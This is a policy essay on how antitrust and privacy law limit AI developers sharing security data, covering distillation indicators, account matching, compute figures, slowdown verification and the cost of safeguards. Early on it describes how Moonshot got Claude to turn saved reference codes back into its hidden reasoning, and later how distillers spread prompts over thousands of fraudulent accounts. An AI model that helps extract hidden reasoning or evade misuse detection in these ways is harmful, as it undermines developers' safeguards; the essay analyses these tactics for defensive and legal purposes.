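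| Network address | A link between accounts that use the same servers | Sometimes which company is behind an account |
| Account identifier, such as an email address | A way to find the same user on their own service | That this person or company uses the sender's model |
| Payment detail | A link between accounts that share a card | Who pays, and possibly for which plan |
| Named organisation | A better idea of the attacker's aims and resources | That the organisation uses the sender's model |
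| Usage history | Patterns that no single request shows | How much a customer buys, when and for what |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a technique that the Chinese developer Moonshot used to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic hides Claude's raw reasoning from customers and returns a reference code in its place. Moonshot saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Any developer with a similar system can test for the same flaw without knowing who exploited it.

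A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same prompt always produces the same hash, so two companies can look for matches without sending each other the text. With an ordinary hash, though, changing one word produces a completely different code, so an attacker can avoid a match by rewording the prompt.

Raw prompts are occasionally much more sensitive than they appear in the table. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude. Some of these conversations contained confidential information from multinational companies. If Anthropic had forwarded those prompts to rivals as samples of an attack, it would also have disclosed the secrets of businesses that didn't know Claude was involved.

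Account identifiers can expose innocent customers too. Attackers often use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call a model, so the account in the logs may belong to a bank whose key was stolen. Naming the bank to a rival would reveal that it is a customer and that it had a security failure, which the rival's sales staff could mention in a pitch. The rival doesn't need the key either, since it works only on the service that issued it.

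### Poaching and dividing up customers

Antitrust law is more concerned that rivals will use customer information to divide up customers than to compete for them. A company that learns who buys from a rival can offer those customers a better deal, which may hurt the rival but is ordinary competition and usually benefits customers. If two developers know which large accounts each of them serves, however, they can agree not to pursue each other's accounts, and each can check that the other is complying. Dividing up customers in this way is illegal per se. That risk is a good reason for the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 to deny its protection to exchanges of customer lists.

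Antitrust law sometimes lets competitors name bad customers to each other. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association et al. v. United States* (1925). Some building contractors arranged cement for a single job with several manufacturers, then ordered more than the job required. According to Quimbee's *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*, the manufacturers' trade association told its members which contractors were over-ordering and circulated lists of those who were late in paying. The Court held that sellers may jointly gather and share information that lets them *individually* prevent this kind of fraud.

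The decision helps developers that want to warn one another about accounts opened with stolen cards. It helps less with warnings about a customer that pays full price and then uses the answers in a way the contract forbids. The contractors were obtaining cement that the manufacturers didn't owe them, but this customer received what it had paid for.

### One customer behind thousands of accounts

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is the most important case because companies can rarely detect it from the least sensitive layers alone. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial distillation* is distilling another company's model in violation of that company's terms. Chinese developers often do it through "transfer stations", resellers that open thousands of accounts under false names.

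A single distillation prompt can look like a legitimate customer's normal work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes several common distillation methods, such as asking a model to grade answers and explain its marks, and warns that all of them also have harmless uses.

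Individual accounts can look normal too. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The average account therefore sent about six requests a day:

300,000 ÷ 5,380 ÷ 10 ≈ 5.6

An office worker could easily send more than that. To find such a campaign, a developer has to link the accounts, usually through network addresses, payment details and patterns of use. Anthropic traced its first three campaigns partly this way, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

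Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had already said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

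Two days after the Bloomberg story, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, warned that the companies might face prosecution if they shared large amounts of user data or information that could help them set prices. FDD is right about which information is risky, but a civil suit is much more likely than a prosecution because the Justice Department normally reserves criminal charges for agreements such as price-fixing.

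A more detailed plan came in June from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes that US developers, cloud companies and services that route requests between models share four kinds of indicator:

- account indicators
- network origins
- behavioral patterns, such as similar prompts from many accounts
- hashed prompts

The companies would put hashes of suspicious signals in a common database, and similar or matching entries from different members would suggest a campaign. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist content so that each can remove it quickly. The comparison is limited because a terrorist video is the same wherever it appears, while a request for step-by-step reasoning may come from a distiller on one service and a mathematics teacher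 on another.

CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users from any legal protection for sharing, along with commercially sensitive information "not directly related to the threat". The number of requests from a suspicious account is directly related to the threat, so this exclusion would not cover it, but if the suspicion is wrong, a rival learns how much a legitimate customer buys. The sender could avoid this by reporting only that the account matches a known pattern.

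### When the suspect is also a competitor

Distillers are often paying customers. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers. These companies also sell models that compete with the ones they copy.

In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, said the US developers considered the use a breach of contract because its purpose was to train competing models. OpenAI's terms, as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, prohibit customers from using its outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", which protects the company's sales as well as safety.

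Training a model on Claude's answers, known as distillation, also creates a safety problem because the new model can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject.

Experts disagree about how much the Chinese companies gain from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of those companies' development strategy. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, though she was speaking before Anthropic and the agencies published their September findings. Evidence of a large gain would help an antitrust defendant by making the security threat look more serious, but it would also show how much the US companies could profit from cutting off cheaper competitors.

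The definition of distillation determines who can end up on a shared list. CNAS counts only copying for the benefit of a foreign adversary. The Forum's brief focuses on malicious actors and breaches of a developer's terms. It doesn't mention nationality, so its definition could include an American start-up that trained a cheap coding model on Claude's answers. That start-up would be a more dangerous plaintiff than Moonshot, because it could show a US court which services it had lost and what that cost. Moonshot had no business relationship to lose, since Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

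### Sharing an indicator and agreeing on a response

Just Security quotes the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as saying at a June hearing that the Forum's members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. In his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

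The Forum's caution has a legal basis. A company that tells a rival an account looks suspicious is exchanging information, but if the two agree to ban the account, they are jointly refusing to deal. Courts sometimes condemn such a *group boycott* per se. But "countering" distillation also includes purely technical work, such as summarising a model's reasoning to make it less useful for training. Existing law probably lets the Forum discuss such measures more than it has.

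AI developers could break antitrust law with a common ban list even if every entry were accurate, because the offence would be agreeing to refuse service. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court found the boycott illegal and added that it would have been illegal even if state law had prohibited the copying.

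Courts have since become more lenient. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a buying group that had expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. That decision might not help the Forum's members much, since together they control most access to the strongest US models.

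A common list would also make mistaken bans more harmful. If Anthropic wrongly bans a software company, the company can switch to GPT or Gemini while it appeals, but it would lose access to all three if the developers had agreed to honor one another's bans. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity.

Independent decisions reduce both risks. The sender can share the indicator, the evidence for it and how confident it is. Each recipient then searches its own logs, applies its own terms and decides for itself whether to ban, limit or keep watching the account. It shouldn't have to report its decision to the others, and nobody should penalise it for keeping the customer. Several developers may still ban the same obvious fraudster, each for its own reasons.

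Anthropic's handling of a dating-app scam comes close to this approach. A Chinese studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people over two weeks, while other companies' models suggested replies and made profile pictures. Anthropic banned the studio's Claude accounts and sent other developers the findings relevant to their services. It also said it had worked with them to disrupt the studio's use of several models. This cooperation carries little antitrust risk if each developer decided for itself how to respond, but an advance promise to copy one another's bans would have made it a joint refusal to deal.

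The security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. A developer can do this on its own. If several developers agreed to do it, they would be agreeing to sell some customers a worse product, and a business they had wrongly suspected might never find out why its answers were poor. The agencies' recommendation would not bind a court reviewing such an agreement.

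*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes an AI security bill that its sponsors say would let companies "coordinate their responses" to threats. But the bill's protection for information sharing and assistance excludes boycotts, so a binding ban list could still be illegal even if Congress passes the bill.

### Matching accounts

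Imagine that two developers want to find abusers who use both their services. Company A has 200,000 business customers and has flagged 500 as suspicious. Company B has 150,000 and has flagged 400. Both convert their customers' billing email addresses into hashes by the same method and compare them. They could do this in three ways:

| What they compare | Matches | Who the matches are |
|---|---|---|
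| A's flagged accounts with B's flagged accounts | 60 | Accounts that both already suspect |
| All of A's accounts with B's flagged accounts | 150 | The same 60, plus 90 that only B suspects |
| All of A's accounts with all of B's accounts | 45,000 | Every customer the two companies share |

Matching only flagged accounts reveals little. Each company learns that 60 suspicious customers also use its rival, which is 0.03 percent of A's customers. Neither company is likely to compete for these customers, and both have a stronger reason to investigate them.

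The second comparison is more useful because A discovers 90 suspects it had missed. But A also learns that these 90 apparently ordinary customers buy from B, and B may be wrong about some of them. A should therefore send the matches to its investigators and keep them away from its sales staff.

Comparing the full lists is much riskier. A learns which 45,000 of its customers, or 22.5 percent, also buy from B, and therefore which 155,000 don't. A could offer discounts to the customers who already have an alternative and raise prices for the rest. If the companies repeated the comparison every month, each could also see which customers had started or stopped using the other's service, information they would need to police a deal to divide the market.

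Hashing does little to protect the full lists. Since A knows the method, it can buy a directory of 10 million business email addresses, hash them all and look for the results on B's list. At a million hashes a second, the hashing takes ten seconds. *Private set intersection*, a cryptographic technique, prevents this by showing the companies only their matches. But in a full comparison, the 45,000 matches are themselves the sensitive information. The technique works better for flagged accounts, as does having a neutral third party compare the lists and return only the matches.

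Even a list of flagged accounts is safe to share only if the companies flag accounts on good evidence of misuse. The security agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit and for traffic on the scale of a large business. Both signs also fit a valuable new customer. If B flagged 30,000 accounts on volume alone, its list of suspects would closely resemble a list of its best customers. Before telling other companies about an account, B should have further evidence, such as a stolen card or the same templated prompts on hundreds of other accounts.

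Email addresses may also be a poor way to match distillers. Alibaba's operators used disposable addresses, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to another. Servers and payment cards may reveal more connections, but resellers change those too, so the companies would have to compare them often and quickly.

### Privacy law

An exchange that satisfies antitrust law can still break privacy law. In the United States, the main concern is the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what communications providers may disclose about their customers. One exception lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property. CNAS considers the Act's application to sharing across the industry unsettled and wants official guidance on the existing exceptions.

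The Act is strictest about the content of messages. It generally lets a provider give other customer records to anyone except a government body, so a developer may find it easier to justify sending an account identifier to a competitor than to the FBI. Under antitrust law, sharing with the competitor is riskier, because the FBI doesn't compete with the developer. Hashed prompts are harder to classify. CNAS treats them as non-content signals, but a court might disagree, since a hash can confirm that a customer sent a particular message.

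In the EU, email addresses are usually personal data, and hashing them doesn't necessarily change that if the recipient can match them to its own customers. Preventing fraud can be a lawful reason to use such data. But B would struggle to explain why it needed to send A the details of 150,000 customers to look for a few hundred suspects.

Contracts can be stricter still. According to CNAS, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, guarantees customers that it won't share their prompts or the models' answers with the models' developers. Anthropic may therefore see little of a distillation campaign that reaches Claude through AWS, and an antitrust exemption would not release AWS from its guarantee.

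## Is compute data safety information or capacity information?

Compute data is often both. *Compute*, the computing power a developer uses to train and run its models, is one of the few things regulators can measure before anyone has tested a model. It also limits how much the developer can sell and how quickly it can build its next product. The total compute for a model already on sale is mainly useful for safety work. But a rival that knows how busy a company's chips are, or how many more it plans to buy, can use that information to set its own prices and investment.

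### Why safety work needs compute data

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so lawmakers use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that level or learning that it will. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to besthub.dev, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, for developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

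Compute is only a rough guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. But it is easier to count than capability, which makes it attractive to people who want to check whether companies are keeping a promise to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed. Enforcing such a policy requires measuring progress, and the number of chips in use is one of the more objective measures available.

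Proposals differ in how much compute data they would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, instead proposes capping the compute that companies use for internal research and taxing what they use below the cap. An inspector enforcing the treaty would mainly need to know where the chips are and how large each training run is. An inspector enforcing the cap would also need to know how each company divides its chips between research and paying customers, which is much more commercially revealing.

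### Why capacity affects price

The European Commission's list of information exchanges condemned as restrictions by object includes exchanges about current and future production capacity. A company can't sell more than it can produce, so competitors who know its capacity can judge how strongly it could respond to them.

Suppose developer A wants to raise its prices by 10 percent but worries that its customers will move to developer B. If A learns that 98 percent of B's chips are busy, it knows that B has little room for new customers, and the price rise looks safe. If only 60 percent are busy, B could take many of A's customers, so A will probably leave its prices alone. In both cases, A bases its decision on B's *capacity utilization*, the share of its capacity in use, without learning anything about B's prices.

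Capacity figures also help companies enforce an illegal agreement. If several developers have agreed to limit sales, a member whose chips are suddenly much busier may be cheating. The others can see the increase in the capacity figures without access to its sales records.

Instead of raising prices, a developer that runs short of compute can make users wait longer for answers, tighten their usage limits or hold back a feature that needs a lot of computing power. Customers then pay the same for a worse product, which is roughly what a group of ChatGPT subscribers claim happened to them.

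### *Bryant v. Microsoft*

In October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) describes Microsoft as OpenAI's investor, supplier and competitor. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2024, had a contract that made it OpenAI's only cloud computing provider, and sold its own chatbot, Copilot. The subscribers allege that Microsoft used the contract to ration OpenAI's compute while it prepared its own products, and that ChatGPT became slower, less capable and too expensive as a result.

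Their main evidence is the price of *tokens*, the short pieces of text by which OpenAI charges software developers who use its models. The subscribers allege that OpenAI's token prices were 136 to 200 times those of its competitors during a price war in early 2025. In what the subscribers call "a powerful natural experiment", Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google in June 2025, and token prices allegedly fell by 80 percent immediately.

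These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Even after an 80 percent cut, OpenAI would still have charged 27 to 40 times as much as its competitors if their prices had stayed the same. A shortage of compute could not explain all of that difference. More efficient software or tougher competition could also have contributed to the price cut.

The subscribers also paid a monthly fee of about $20 rather than buying tokens, and by their own account that price hardly changed. One who joined in February 2023 and another who joined in April 2025, two months before the restriction eased, both report paying $20. To show that they overpaid, they therefore have to prove that the service would have been better if OpenAI had had more compute, which is harder than proving a price rise.

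The subscribers asked for triple damages and a court order splitting off Microsoft's generative AI business (Mealey's, *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership*, 2025). Microsoft responded that the partnership "promotes competition, innovation, and responsible AI development", in a statement reported by PYMNTS. In December 2025, it asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration (Riley, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*, 2025). At a hearing in April 2026, it argued that the alleged injury was indirect and speculative (Miller, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, 2026).

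Judge P. Casey Pitts has since refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. As a result, no court has decided whether a shortage of compute made ChatGPT worse or more expensive.

The case concerns control over a competitor's supply, not an exchange of information. But some developers that supply their rivals already have capacity data about them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum and rent computing power to other AI companies. A cloud division may know how many chips a rival rents and how heavily it uses them. Its parent company should keep those records from the people who price and plan its own models, whether or not it takes part in any safety exchange.

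### Calculating the length of a training run

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform each second, and manufacturers publish it. *Utilization* here means the share of peak speed that the chips achieve during training, which is different from capacity utilization. This share is well below 100 percent because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

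Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilization is 40 percent. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 31 times the EU threshold and three times California's. The cluster would pass the EU threshold in less than three days and California's in about 29 days. If the developer told a rival only that its new model had used more than 10^25 FLOP, the rival would learn almost nothing, because it would already expect that of any new frontier model.

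The exact total is more revealing, because a rival can run the calculation backwards. If it knows the compute budget, the number of chips and the utilization, it can work out how long the run will take:

3.1 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.8 million seconds

That is about 90 days. If the run began on 1 October, it should end around 30 December. The rival can then add the developer's usual testing period to guess the release date, even if the developer has never mentioned one.

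Since peak speed is public, anyone who knows three of the other four numbers can calculate the last one. A lawyer who approves each figure separately could therefore miss what the figures reveal together. One message might give the size of a cluster in a warning about its security, and another might give the compute budget in a discussion of legal thresholds. A rival could combine them with a reasonable guess about utilization, such as 30 to 50 percent, and estimate that the run would take 72 to 120 days. That estimate is imprecise but could still help it plan a launch. A rival that also rented the chips to the developer might already know the utilization.

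A developer can avoid most of this by giving a broad range. If it says the run will use between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, a rival that knows everything else about the cluster can conclude only that training will take between 29 and 289 days. Safety researchers can still tell from the range roughly how large the model is.

### Five kinds of compute data

This table ranks the main kinds of compute data from the least sensitive to the most, assuming that none of them is public:

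| Compute data | Use in safety work | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute of a released model | Applying legal thresholds and comparing models of similar size | Roughly how much computing went into a product it can already test |
| Current number of chips | Estimating the largest run the developer could attempt | The upper limit on current sales and training |
| Split between training, serving customers and safety research | Checking a cap on research or a promise to fund safety work | Whether the developer is putting current sales or its next model first |
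| Capacity utilization | Checking whether chips are idle during a pause | Whether the developer could take on more customers now |
| Planned capacity | Forecasting when much larger models will be possible | How much the developer could sell and train in future |

Planned capacity comes last because large data centers can take years to build, which gives competitors time to react. A developer that learns of a rival's unannounced plan to triple its capacity may cancel its own expansion, or the two may reach an understanding that neither will build too much. Either way, customers could face higher prices long after the exchange. Many developers announce their largest projects to impress investors, and repeating what they have already announced is much less sensitive.

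Utilization is more competitively sensitive than the current number of chips because the number alone doesn't show how many are free. Utilization also changes quickly, so a regular exchange would be much more useful to a rival than a single report.

The split is sensitive mainly when it changes. If the share of chips serving customers falls from 60 to 45 percent in a month while the share used for training rises, the developer has probably started a large new run. The share for safety research is the least revealing, provided the developer reports only a percentage. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. An auditor could confirm such a promise without publishing any totals. As with incident rates, adding a count would reveal the total. If a developer reports that it uses 20,000 chips for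 safety research, or 5 percent of its capacity, readers can calculate that it has 400,000 chips.

### How much outsiders can already see

Developers might object that compute data is hardly secret. Listed companies publish their spending, satellites photograph data centers, and research groups estimate the training compute of well-known models. If a rival can look a figure up, hearing it in a private safety discussion should make no difference.

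Company filings support this objection only in part. They report capital spending in dollars, usually every quarter, and a company such as Amazon or Google buys data centers for many purposes besides its own AI models. Even if a filing showed that a developer spent $10 billion on AI chips and the equipment around them, that could mean 200,000 chips at $50,000 each or more than 330,000 at $30,000. Some developers, such as OpenAI, publish less because they don't have to release the regular accounts that US stock market rules require of public companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

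Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is visible from above and shows roughly how much power a building can use. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives an approximate number of chips. If a site can use 150 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site has room for about 100,000 chips.

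Errors at each step compound. If the site's power were between 100 and 200 megawatts, it could hold about 67,000 to 133,000 chips. A rival that knew the exact compute budget from the earlier example, but knew only this range of chip counts and assumed utilization of 30 to 50 percent, would estimate that the run would last 54 to 180 days.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are also approximate. Those it labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, those labeled "likely" by a factor of about ten, and those labeled "speculative" by a factor of about thirty. If a run lasted 90 days, a rival that used a "confident" estimate and knew the exact number of chips and their utilization could still calculate a length anywhere from about 30 to 270 days.

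Outside estimates are therefore good enough to show which companies have the most computing power and whether a released model passed a legal threshold, but they are much less useful for predicting when a company will finish its next model. A private exchange could supply the missing precision without the developer volunteering a number. If the developer confirmed to a rival that Epoch AI's estimate of its cluster was correct, the rival would know the figure while everyone else remained uncertain.

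Satellite images also don't show whether the chips in a building are training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. A developer's capacity utilization and the split between uses remain largely private unless the developer discloses them, and both are near the sensitive end of the ranking.

### Checking a promise to slow down

A promise to slow down is the hardest case because the data that would prove a company is keeping it is similar to the data a cartel would want. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a training delay, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). A competitor considering a similar delay might ask for proof that Anthropic had not secretly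 used its chips to train the model in the meantime.

The obvious proof would be a record of what the chips were doing, but this would also show how much capacity Anthropic had to spare. On the invented cluster of 100,000 chips, a six-week delay frees about 100 million chip-hours:

100,000 × 24 × 42 ≈ 101 million

A developer could use that time to serve more customers, who might get faster answers or higher usage limits while they waited for the next model. A rival that knew about the extra capacity in advance could prepare for this competition, or learn that none was coming because the developer planned to use the chips for other research.

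Independent evaluators could check the promise without passing this information on, by inspecting a cluster's records and reporting only that no large training run had started before the agreed date. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving an outside team the same kind of access as employees, and called this the key step for verifying promises about pace. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

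Evaluators can also check promises that can't be verified from compute totals. Parekh reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company's chips could be equally busy whether or not it kept to the waiting period, so someone would have to check which model its researchers were using.

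An agreement to slow down does not become lawful because the companies use an evaluator. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and verification, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed. The subscribers who sued four developers in September have mostly public statements as evidence. If the companies had also sent one another monthly reports on their chip use, the plaintiffs could argue that the companies used those reports to enforce the deal.

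Anthropic's delay carries less risk because the company describes it as its own decision and announced it publicly. A joint limit would be safest if Congress imposed it because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. The government could then collect the compute data itself, and no developer would need to see another's.

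## May rivals compare what safety costs them?

Rivals can usually compare the resources a safeguard requires with little antitrust risk if they describe a property of the method, such as how much extra computing it needs. Comparing their own budgets, salaries or costs per query is much riskier, because a company's costs help competitors predict its prices and investment. The subject is hard to avoid in safety talks, since engineers who hear about a new filter will soon ask what it costs to run.

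### Costs and quality

Six kinds of information are likely to come up:

| Information | Cost or quality? | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | Cost | Cut its own budget to match |
| Number of safety staff | Cost | Estimate the budget or future hiring |
| Researchers' pay | Cost | Offer its own candidates less |
| Computing power set aside for safety | Cost, because those chips can't serve customers | Judge how much capacity the sender is giving up |
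| Extra cost of running a filter on each query | Cost | Estimate the sender's profit margin, if the figure is in money |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | Quality | Approach the customers most affected |

A wrongly refused request costs the developer very little, but it gives the customer a worse product. The 2026 AI bill does not protect exchanges of "price or cost information", and a developer could therefore argue that a refusal rate is neither. That argument matters less under ordinary antitrust law, because companies compete on quality as well as price.

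### How comparing budgets could lower them

Suppose developer A spends $200 million a year on safety testing and assumes that its competitors spend about the same. At a private meeting, it learns that B spends $80 million. A could halve its budget and still truthfully say that it outspends B. If other developers make the same calculation, they may all end up near $80 million without anyone proposing it. If they promise one another not to spend more, they have agreed to limit competition on quality.

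The comparison could also lead B to spend more, since its safety team could cite A's figure when asking for money. This is more likely if the figures are public, because customers and reporters can then criticise B for spending less. In a private exchange, A learns how much it could save, but its customers don't find out that it was spending more than its competitors.

Safety teams lose little by not sharing their budgets with rivals, because a budget doesn't measure how good the tests are. A company that spends $80 million well may find more dangerous flaws than one that spends $200 million badly.

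### The Agri Stats case

In 2023, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures from most large US chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports comparing their results. Six states joined the suit. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that the exchange of information was itself the violation.

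Agri Stats took its data directly from the processors' accounting systems, including the costs of feed, housing, maintenance, insurance and wages, and the price and buyer of each sale. Figures in its weekly reports were 6 to 13 days old, and those in its monthly reports were usually 30 to 60 days old. The processors accounted for at least 80 percent of pork sales and about 90 percent of chicken and turkey sales. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to supermarkets, restaurants, farmers or workers.

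Agri Stats removed the processors' names from the figures but told subscribers which processors had taken part, and many subscribers worked out which figures belonged to whom. An official at Tyson, one of the largest processors, testified that Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, which let him recognise the same plant in different reports. An employee at Butterball, a turkey company, boasted of identifying competitors "with 100% certainty". AI developers would face the same problem if an exact safety budget appeared in two supposedly anonymous tables.

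The best evidence of harm concerned prices. The government's economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price when Agri Stats showed it was low as to cut a price when Agri Stats showed it was high. After Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports, pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent, after accounting for other causes. These results don't show how much harm the cost figures did, because processors received cost figures along with data on prices and output. The Justice Department objected to sharing costs on more theoretical grounds. It argued that costs are closely tied to prices, so a company that knows a rival's costs can better predict what the rival will charge.

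No court decided whether Agri Stats had broken the law. The judge refused in April 2026 to rule for the company without a trial, according to American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), and the two sides settled in May. The settlement needs the judge's approval, but an interim order already requires Agri Stats to follow its terms. With some exceptions, Agri Stats must:

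- stop selling its sales reports
- report averages instead of figures for a single company or plant
- stop naming participants or showing how they rank
- use data that is at least 45 days old on average, and wait at least 90 days before reporting decisions about production
- offer its reports to anyone in the United States, on terms as good as those for processors

In reports that cover at least half of US sales in a segment, each average must include at least three processors, and no processor may supply more than 70 percent of the data. These rules are much looser than the old health-care safety zone, which required five contributors and limited each to 25 percent of the data. If only three AI developers contributed to an average, each could subtract its own figure to find the average of the other two.

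The settlement binds only Agri Stats, so AI developers can't use it as a safe harbor. It does show that the Justice Department will accept some sharing of cost data if the figures are averages that customers and workers can also buy. The rule on public access is especially relevant to safety budgets, because customers who could see average spending fall might ask their own supplier whether it had made cuts. But a critic quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* thought the settlement would encourage processors to get around its limits by sharing more data publicly.

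### The case for sharing costs

Comparing costs can also help companies become more efficient. Agri Stats' president said the reports had helped chicken producers cut costs and expand production, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). The Justice Department accepted that sharing information can help less efficient companies catch up, but warned that companies may invest less in better methods if rivals can quickly copy them.

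The argument for sharing is stronger when the information is the cost of a particular safeguard. A developer that expects a filter to add 25 percent to its computing bill may decide not to use one. If it learns that a good filter adds only 1 percent, it has much less reason to go without. Its customers get a safer product at almost the same price, and the developer that shared the figure hasn't revealed its prices or its total spending on safety.

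Anthropic has published how much computing its constitutional classifiers add. These are AI models that check conversations with Claude and block those likely to help someone make a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that running Claude with the first deployable version took 23.7 percent more computing than running Claude alone. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the successor would add about 1 percent if it guarded Claude Opus 4.

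Most of the saving comes from giving most conversations only a check that uses very little compute. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to calculations Claude has already made, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier.

The improvement in wrongly refused requests is less certain. Anthropic found that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but this was only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The new version refused 0.05 percent of requests in a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic calls an 87 percent drop. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for the older type of system, and by that measure refusals fell by only about a third.

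A company that wants to know whether the new filter would annoy its customers therefore has to test it on its own traffic. As with cyber tests, a standard test would make the developers' products easier to compare. Agri Stats similarly made the processors' accounts easier to compare by converting them to common measures.

### A percentage or a price

Anthropic's figures describe how well a method works, and they don't reveal what Anthropic pays to answer a query. That depends on private facts such as the price of its chips and how efficiently it uses them. Suppose a developer tells a rival that its filter adds 1 percent to the cost of answering a query, or 0.005 cents. The rival can divide the second figure by the first:

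0.005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.5

Answering a query without the filter therefore costs the developer about half a cent. If customers pay an average of 0.8 cents per query, the rival also knows that the developer has little room to cut its prices. The rival's engineers could have judged whether the filter was affordable from the percentage alone.

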